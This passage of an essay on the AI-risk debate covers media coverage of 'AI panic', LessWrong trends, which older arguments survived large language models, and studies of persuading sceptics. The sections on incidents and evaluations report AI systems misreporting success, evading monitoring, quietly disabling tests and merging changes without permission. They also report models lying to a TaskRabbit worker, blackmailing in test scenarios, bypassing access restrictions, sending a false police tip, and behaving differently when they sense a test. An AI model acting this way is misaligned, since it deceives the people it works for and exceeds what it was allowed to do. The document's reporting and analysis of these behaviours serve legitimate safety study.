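Weiss-Blatt's history, subtitled "The Year Of AI Panic", begins in June 2022 with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose claim that one of the company's language models was sentient met mostly with scepticism. In her account, the Bing transcript was the turning point, after which news outlets competed to publish the most alarming headline. TIME's cover of 12 June 2023 read "The End of Humanity". Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, said that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

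She also blames money. By her figures, effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. She reports that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds and the foundation Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's. She quotes Steven Pinker's complaint that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 people from dying of malaria.

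The funding helps explain how two small organisations could publish letters that reached front pages around the world, but not why the Bing transcript drew so many readers. A reader objected that the people Techdirt's writer criticised had voiced the same concerns for more than a decade, long before there was much AI to worry about, and that she mocked them without addressing their arguments. "Panic" also implies that the fear was out of proportion to the danger, which she mostly assumes rather than shows.

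Weiss-Blatt's description of the coverage has more support. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found reporting on ChatGPT swung between utopian and dystopian extremes. But Weiss-Blatt relied on the most extreme statements she could find, which cannot show how common such statements were.

### Counting the coverage

Nerlich's count covers the longest period. On 8 June 2023 she searched a news database for articles that mentioned both existential risk and AI, and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. The number rose markedly from about 2017, well before ChatGPT. Only about 200 of the articles were in British newspapers, which published the first in 2007 and averaged roughly a dozen a year from then on. The count includes articles that mention AI as one danger among several.

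The speakers in the British articles also changed. The futurist Ray Kurzweil disappeared after 2007, while Bostrom remained throughout. Rees and his new centre dominated from 2012, Musk appeared more often from 2015, and Hinton joined them in 2023. Nerlich wrote that she had previously heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres, but now saw it everywhere.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, measured Wall Street Journal coverage of all kinds of AI risk by counting articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Their share of all articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest increase after 2022. Shen sorted the recurring themes into seven categories of risk, four of which were prominent enough to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. The category for failures of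 AI systems themselves, which includes the most severe failures, was not prominent enough to track this way.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* takes the closest look at ChatGPT's effect, covering 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites. The researchers used software to find language about danger in sentences that mentioned AI. Two people then read 200 of these sentences from before the release and 200 from after it, so the last two rows give a pair of figures.

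| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 50 articles a month with language about danger before the release and 377 after it. Most of the increase came from growth in AI coverage overall, since the share of articles that mentioned danger rose by only about a fifth. The tone also became more alarmed, which the researchers attributed largely to specific abuses such as fraud, and secondly to vaguer worries. Their figures support the claim that coverage became more fearful, but not that it was mainly about extinction.

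Public interest in extinction also seems to have been brief. The Effective Altruism Forum member who studied Google searches found that interest in existential risk jumped in the spring of 2023 and then fell back.

### What changed on LessWrong

The researchers who collected 901 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after ChatGPT also examined whether the posts discussed "abstract" or "tangible" risk, a distinction they drew after reading a sample. Abstract posts dealt with ideas such as instrumental convergence and a superintelligence that kills everyone. Tangible posts dealt mostly with people misusing existing systems. One reported that anyone with a single GPU and less than $200 could remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model.

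They then used software to classify 884 of the posts. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. One abstract example imagined tiny robots taking all matter on Earth apart to make paperclips.
2. A language model turned every sentence and post into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. It split long posts into sections and averaged their scores.
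3. For each kind of risk, a post's score was 70% its similarity to the closest example and 30% its average similarity to all 32.
4. The higher score decided the category.

Suppose a post scores 0.60 against the closest tangible example and 0.30 on average. Its tangible score is 0.51. If the abstract figures are 0.50 and 0.40, its abstract score is 0.47, so the software labels the post tangible by a margin of 0.04.

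By this method, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it, though most posts were still abstract. Because many posts mixed the two, the researchers also used a stricter measure. They dropped the 45% of posts that the software was least sure about and compared the gap between the two scores in the rest. The gap shifted toward the tangible, with a *d* of 0.41 after ChatGPT and 0.29 after GPT-4, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.41 means that a random post from after the release has a 61% chance of being more tangible than one from before, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. The GPT-4 result was less secure, and lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded more of the doubtful posts.

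To check the software, three people independently classified 40 posts, then agreed on an answer for each. The software matched their answers on 34 of the 40 posts (85%), while any two of the people had initially agreed about 80% of the time. This is a good result, but with only 40 posts the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. One of the tangible examples also names ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before its release, so later posts might have scored as more tangible partly because of their vocabulary.

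The researchers found that 94% of authors had written about both kinds of risk, and concluded that the forum had not split into camps. That share is surprisingly high for authors who averaged only two posts each, and it fell to 2.3% when only the most clear-cut posts were counted. Still, the 94% figure fits the finding that most posts combined the two subjects.

The study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came in the same year. The rise in tangible posts also doesn't mean that LessWrong's members had become more worried about a machine acting on its own, since "tangible" mostly meant misuse by people. The members had been discussing AI for years, so they are a poor guide to how the public reacted.

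### How people who worked with AI described it

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 44 people who worked in AI, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. Their software grouped words used in similar contexts. One group from Twitter, which they labelled "Existential Risk", included "singularity", "destroy" and "wipe out". Dozens of other groups covered topics such as bias, lost jobs and robot vacuum cleaners.

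They found that people disagreed mainly about three things: whether developers should build AI from rules written by experts or let its abilities emerge from data, whether AI was a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. The second resembles Karnofsky's dispute with Tallinn over tool AI, but now people were arguing about a product they had tried. In 2023 a data scientist said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." A software engineer thought the talk of coworkers was mostly marketing.

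On the third dispute, people tended to stress either the benefits or the dangers, rarely both. The dangers they raised included racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. The same software engineer said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". The researchers found their English-speaking interviewees through LinkedIn events, so the study is better evidence of which arguments people used than of how many people held each view.

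Anthis and colleagues also suggest that warnings can backfire when people shorten them. An investor may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "Superintelligence is coming". Their example is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he co-founded OpenAI and knew why it began.

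## Which older arguments survived large language models

Four of the oldest disputes in the debate began as arguments about hypothetical machines. People disagreed over whether a capable AI would understand what they meant, whether it would remain a tool, whether it would arrive suddenly, and whether it was too far off to matter. With LLMs, they could check their arguments against real systems, and the results did not always favour the same side.

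### Would an AI understand what people mean?

Yudkowsky used to explain the difficulty with a story about a wish-granting machine. Someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, but forgets to add that she should get out unhurt. Sceptics answered that a machine that misunderstood the wish so badly would be too stupid to threaten anyone.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in a 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He expected a superintelligence to understand its makers perfectly but still pursue the goal they had given its simpler predecessor. In his view, they would have to write that goal before any machine was clever enough to help them.

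Ten years later, GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. In October 2023 the AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that MIRI's staff should now consider alignment easier than they had thought. He distinguished three things an AI might do with human values:

- understand them, perhaps without revealing what it knows
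- report them, so that people can describe an outcome and get a reliable verdict on it
- care about them, so that they guide its own actions

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He argued that MIRI had treated getting a machine to report human value judgments as a hard problem, and that GPT-4 could already do this almost as well as an average person. Developers might one day use such judgments as the objective for a more powerful machine.

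In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said that getting a value into an AI's preferences was a different problem from getting it into the AI's predictions. Bensinger compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good. He argued that programming a machine to do this is easy but does not make it want to follow the advice. Nate Soares added that answering ordinary moral questions is a poor test of whether a goal would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue with all its power.

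Bensinger also explained why teaching an AI to care about human goals might be harder than teaching it to understand them. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, so training corrects those beliefs. But an AI whose hidden goal is to calculate digits of pi can score as well as one that shares its programmers' goals, if it believes that pleasing them will help. A reader called 1a3orn objected that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad conduct as easily as false statements. That is true of conduct they can see, but penalties do not help them tell apart motives that produce the same conduct.

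The argument then turned to what MIRI had claimed years earlier, and the old texts support both sides. MIRI warned in a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, that a machine clever enough to work out its makers' intentions might not pursue them. The same passage called it "implausible if not impossible" to write those intentions out for a machine, even for simple tasks. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* had also said that, in Yudkowsky's view, an AI told to make people happy would know they did not want to be drugged but would drug them anyway.

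Settling who had claimed what would require a text from before GPT-3 in which MIRI imagined a machine that judged outcomes reliably without caring about them, and estimated how much of the alignment problem remained. The nearest candidate is a page on Arbital, a website that explained alignment. It describes a hypothetical function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, with the comment that this "probably solves the whole problem". That favours Barnett, but such a function would have to be right even about futures that only a superintelligence could bring about, and GPT-4 had shown only that it could match ordinary human judgement.

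Yudkowsky and Bensinger were right that they had always distinguished understanding human values from caring about them, but Barnett was right that they had also expected it to be hard to get a usable statement of those values. They were also wrong about when AI would master language. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky praised the line. Bensinger later admitted that neither of them had expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability before it could match people at science.

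A year after his essay, Barnett regretted his wording and made the point more simply. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong imagined an AI that would follow a programmed goal so literally that the result would be disastrous, whereas LLMs usually do what the user intends. But not everyone had expected a hand-written goal. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, one participant thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning".

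By 2026 the danger that AI would take instructions too literally was much less convincing, but the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it had appeared in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI systems wrote software. It found severe cases of systems misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about the same number. Some systems reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. This resembles the behaviour in Bensinger's title, on a very small scale. The low rates also fit Barnett's description of systems that usually act as intended.

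### Would AI remain a tool?

Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that a general AI could report answers and leave people to act on them. In 2021 a LessWrong reader asked how his critique had aged. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had written an early rebuttal, replied that GPT-3 and similar systems had shown the line between tools and agents to be "very slippery and unprincipled". He now thought that any capable system would have agency by default and that this was hard to prevent.

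GPT-3 seems an odd example, because it only predicts text. But a short program can turn an LLM's predictions into actions:

1. Give the model a goal and a list of commands, and ask which command to use next.
2. Run the command that the model chooses.
3. Add the result to the text and ask for the next command.
4. Repeat until the model reports that it has finished.

This closely resembles the "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT did it with OpenAI's models, but so unreliably that a commenter on Barnett's essay wrote of a "future-AutoGPT-that-actually-works". Another commenter thought that any agency came from the repeated use of the model and the program around it, not from the model alone. As Karnofsky had expected, chatbots at the end of 2023 still mostly answered and then waited for the next prompt. But people had quickly tried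 to make them act, which Tallinn had feared.

By 2026 AI agents worked. Those in Zhang's sample edited files and ran tests, and some merged their changes into a project's main version without permission. Karnofsky had been right that a general AI could begin as a tool and that programmers would choose whether to let it act, but he had underestimated how often they would let it. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2012 that getting human approval would often be more trouble than it was worth. That explains the shift from tools to agents better than Gwern's claim that agency develops by default, because developers built and sold agents on purpose.

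### Sudden or gradual progress

In the first version of the case for AI risk, a single system jumps from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months or less. No system had done this by the end of 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 over four years, each more capable than the last. A commenter told Yudkowsky that the world had turned out "much more gradual than you expected". His defenders could answer that the jump was supposed to begin when AI could do AI research, which GPT-4 could not do by itself.

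In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested had completed, but METR considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. It also acknowledged that its tasks were not hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

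A steady trend is good evidence against a jump that should already have happened, but weaker evidence about the next few years. If an AI's ability doubles every 12 months, three doublings take 36 months. If the first doubling takes 12 months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take about 32 and a half months, a difference that rough measurements could easily miss. After eight years, however, ability has grown 256-fold in the first case and more than 32,000-fold in the second.

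The dispute has therefore moved to whether AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen private data, and reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's judgement.

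*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, points out that models scored too close to the top of the company's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to show further gains. Gradual progress has been the better prediction so far, but a later jump remains possible. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities could change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its case for safety.

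### Was superhuman AI too remote to matter?

Between 2014 and 2019, sceptics made several claims about how distant the danger was. Some of them can now be judged.

| Claim | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014: an AI able to outwit people and handle objects better than they do is centuries away | Far too confident about mental skills, while LLMs tell us little about physical ones |
| Ng, 2015: nobody can work productively on the problem yet | Wrong by 2026, when companies and outside groups were testing real systems for dangerous behaviour |
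| Etzioni's survey, 2016: 92.5% of respondents expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never | Undecided until 2041, unless superintelligence arrives sooner |
| LeCun, 2019: nobody has even the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines | Hard to maintain now that LLM agents carry out long tasks |

Ng expected human-level AI to need very different methods from those used in the translation software of 2015. But LLMs came largely from training bigger neural networks on more text, and they translate well. Researchers continued to underestimate progress after ChatGPT, including in their 2023 forecast about mathematics.

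Sceptics can fairly point out that no large language model is a superintelligence. But the claim that superintelligence was far off was also a bad reason to postpone safety work, because that work might itself take decades.

Few sceptics had supported their dates with a forecast. Karnofsky had stated that arguments for expecting advanced AI after 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent", and Barnett objected in March 2022 that he had given some himself. Karnofsky replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that these were reasons why AI might take longer than it otherwise would, and that he had seen no forecast that weighed them against everything else. In 2010, Kruel had made much the same complaint about SIAI's probabilities.

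### From thought experiments to incident reports

As people gained real systems to study, they also began to ask for evidence of how those systems behaved, which thought experiments about paperclip factories and coffee robots could not provide. The Bing transcript of February 2023 was evidence of this kind, although Roose had invited the chatbot to adopt a dark persona.

OpenAI arranged more deliberate tests before it released GPT-4 the following month. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself, and found it ineffective at both. In one test described in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had helped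 set up the exchange, so it showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, but not that the model had a plan of its own.

Such testing soon became routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first with a detailed alignment assessment. Its researchers also placed leading models in invented scenarios, where some resorted to blackmail. In later case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic said the aim was to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models".

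The blackmail looked like instrumental convergence, but Anthropic traced it to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also said that newer models no longer showed the behaviour. If that explanation is right, the models were imitating a familiar story rather than working out that survival would serve their goals. A copied motive can still do harm. Human writing also includes many villains, which complicates an argument by Quintin Pope, summarised in a post on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that training on such writing will make AI systems more like people.

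Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real computer systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune reported that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

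In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" by August 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They accepted the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked, so the reassurance may not last as models improve.

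### What the incidents show about extinction

These incidents support part of Carlsmith's case because they show that companies can build useful systems that sometimes break rules they appear to understand. They are weaker evidence that AI will seek power. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had stayed within the exercises it was given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hidden evidence or coordinated with other agents. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still continued attacking.

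None of this shows that an AI could permanently take power from humanity. A growing number of incidents also would not show that the systems were getting worse, because incidents increase with use. If 2% of sessions go badly, a thousand sessions produce 20 failures and a million produce 20,000. To detect a trend, researchers need to know how often the systems fail on comparable tasks and how severe those failures are.

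A test that finds no problems is also hard to interpret, because models often notice that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong member cheema (2026) cites an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic had hardly estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

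Safety tests can make a system look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other.

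### Can any result count against the theory?

Sceptics object that the theory behind AI risk predicts nothing, because believers count any behaviour as support for it. They take misbehaviour as evidence that a model is misaligned, and good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding its intentions until it is strong enough to win. Yudkowsky's reaction to LLMs is open to this objection, since he called the rise of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because such systems are so opaque. But he also counted the central role of LLMs as a small update in favour of success, because it might let people use plain language to guide a machine's thinking.

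The best reply is that if bad behaviour counts as evidence for the theory, good behaviour must count against it, though perhaps only weakly, so it is a mistake to raise one's estimate after both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. A dangerous model would pass a test 90% of the time, because it usually hides the goal, while a safe one would pass 99% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 71%. If it passes, the chance falls only to about 18.5%.

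This answers the charge that the theory is empty, but it also shows that a passed test can do little to refute the theory. Supporters can make their beliefs easier to check by saying in advance what would change their minds. One commenter on Barnett's essay would have been reassured if developers could make LLMs that users could not trick into breaking the models' rules, without relying on extra filters. Incident reports could also help show whether harm grows as AI becomes more capable, a test that one sceptic had borrowed from climate change.

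## Which framings changed sceptics' minds

Many sceptics said what evidence they wanted, but few people tested what actually changed their minds. Some tests measured whether people liked a text, some whether they agreed with it, and some whether they gave a different probability of catastrophe afterwards. A reader can like an essay and agree with all of it because it claims nothing controversial, or accept an argument but keep the same probability because they had already taken it into account.

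### AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences the year before. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers disagreed with one another about both. Many of the doubters expected developers to catch faults in testing before release, or to choose an objective that avoided the problem, which is roughly what LeCun had told Russell in 2019.

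Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but a "lasting effect" could be anything from learning a new term to becoming less worried, and Gates had no comparison group. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked (41%) said they had changed their mind about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25%.

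Gates and Collin Burns then ran a pilot study to find out which materials suited this audience. They showed essays and talks to 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three AI conferences. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. "More Is Different for AI", a series of technical essays by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, scored highest on all three measures. A talk by Carlsmith on his argument about power-seeking AI scored lowest for liking and informativeness, and tied for lowest on agreement.

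The written comments help explain the ranking. Participants wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates noticed that effective altruists tended to like the items that did worst, including Carlsmith's talk and an essay by Ajeya Cotra. People worried about AI had apparently been recommending what had persuaded them, even though their readers had different tastes.

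A reader objected that an article on an unrelated topic could have ranked first. Steinhardt's essays are mainly about how AI systems change as they grow, and they discuss the risk only in part of the last of the four posts that participants read. Claims about how AI systems change are easier to agree with than the claim that AI could disempower humanity. The pilot did not measure how likely participants thought a catastrophe was, so it cannot show whether Steinhardt's readers became more worried than Carlsmith's. With 28 participants, it is also weak evidence of how the middle items ranked.

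One of those items was Russell's essay "Of Myths and Moonshine". Field's survey also used an excerpt from it as one of its warnings. That survey did measure changes in opinion, and found hardly any.

Sceptics' reasons also varied too much for one text to answer them all. In 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement interviewed 22 others who thought the risk was small or that the movement gave it too much attention. Some thought programs like GPT-3 lacked something essential to general intelligence that better statistics would not supply. Some doubted that a program could improve itself quickly. Others thought the world was too chaotic for any mind to control, however clever.

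The interviewer was trying to understand the interviewees rather than convert them, and did not count how many held each view. The interviews therefore show which objections a persuader would have to answer, but not which answers work. In the discussion that followed, a former sceptic wrote that Yudkowsky's stories had not been persuasive because they did not use ideas from machine learning, but that Cotra's essay on deep learning probably would have been. Cotra's essay was one of those that did badly with the researchers in Gates's pilot.

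### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, offered people money to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of predicting events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accuracy. Because outcomes as distant as 2100 would come too late to determine the bonuses, the tournament judged accuracy on long-run questions by how well participants predicted each other's answers.

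The table gives the median forecasts about AI from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
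| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Some of the teams' arguments were about the difference between a disaster and extinction. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that killing them would take an AI a lot of effort for little gain. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when nobody would soon find out whether they were right. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is a fair sign of bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts are not, because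 anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in several decades would show the same pattern.

Several participants gave more ordinary explanations for why so few people were persuaded. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details of the question. This person also never felt any connection with their team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another could not remember ever changing their beliefs through written comments, though they had often done so in conversation. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that strangers rarely persuade each other through written comments, but weaker evidence that the arguments could not persuade anyone.

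A survey after the tournament also gives a reason to doubt that sceptics would change their minds if they understood how fast AI was advancing. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and to forecast again. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high under this assumption. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such an AI would do.

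However, the superforecasters did not need a higher probability to support work on the problem. When participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. Campaigners who wanted more money for AI safety might have got further by asking these sceptics for it than by disputing their forecasts.

By late 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI's abilities, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results it achieved, and the experts 24.6%. They had given AI a 2.3% and an 8.6% chance,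 respectively, of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

These results count against the superforecasters' judgement of AI progress, but they do little to settle who was right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were more wrong about green technology. People's accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the long-run risks were.

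### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, this time discussing only AI risk. Half were domain experts worried about AI, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

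The Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptics and concerned participants for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

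Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The institute therefore asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

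One of the institute's examples shows why such a question would not close more of the gap. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, the sceptic will raise the estimate to 3.37%, which is still far below 20%. If it does not, the sceptic will lower the estimate to 0.41%.

The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics doubted arguments with many theoretical steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI seeking power. The concerned trusted long theoretical arguments more, and thought the most important questions were about progress in alignment. These differences came from their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived,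 the comparison Alexander had used against Cowen.

The groups' forecasts came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

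Nobody was persuaded here, since the two questions were about different things. The answers do show that these sceptics doubted how soon AI would become dangerous more than whether it would, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They would have learned nothing new from an argument that AI could someday be dangerous. But the institute had picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so they are a poor guide to how someone with a casual opinion would respond.

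### Members of the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four informal polls, with about 570 Americans in all and 500 in the main one. They ran as follows:

1. Participants gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power.
2. They read one of eleven arguments. Ten were the arguments for existential risk that AI Impacts had listed, and the eleventh was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.
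3. They rated how compelling the argument was, from 1 to 5.
4. They gave the probability again.

In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise, excluding the control argument, was about 1.3 percentage points. Participants' initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, which is higher than most AI researchers' estimates.

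In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate and only seven raised it, though many said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and when it removed them, estimates rose overall. The polls were too small to prove that removing the counterarguments caused the change. If it did, an argument that raises people's estimates when they read it without a reply may lower them in a debate, where someone will answer it.

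The results for the music argument are the best reason to distrust ratings of how compelling an argument is. Participants rated it third most compelling of the eleven, although it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, and it was third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The arguments that raised risk estimates most were about human activity getting out of control: people using AI to build a future that others would hate, AI helping to create catastrophic weapons, and change too fast to steer. Arguments about AI as a new and superior kind of agent, which had been central to the case since Yudkowsky and Bostrom, were less effective. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. This suggests that the short case supporters made in 2023, which relied on the worry of leading scientists,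 was poorly suited to persuading sceptics.

A reader suggested a simpler explanation. The text had told participants that experts gave extinction a probability of, for example, 5%. Anyone who had started well above that had a reason to lower their estimate, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust experts. The ranking of the arguments is also uncertain. If each went to an equal share of the 500 participants, about 45 people read each one, and a single person dropping from 26% to zero would lower that argument's average by almost 0.6 percentage points, nearly half of the whole effect.

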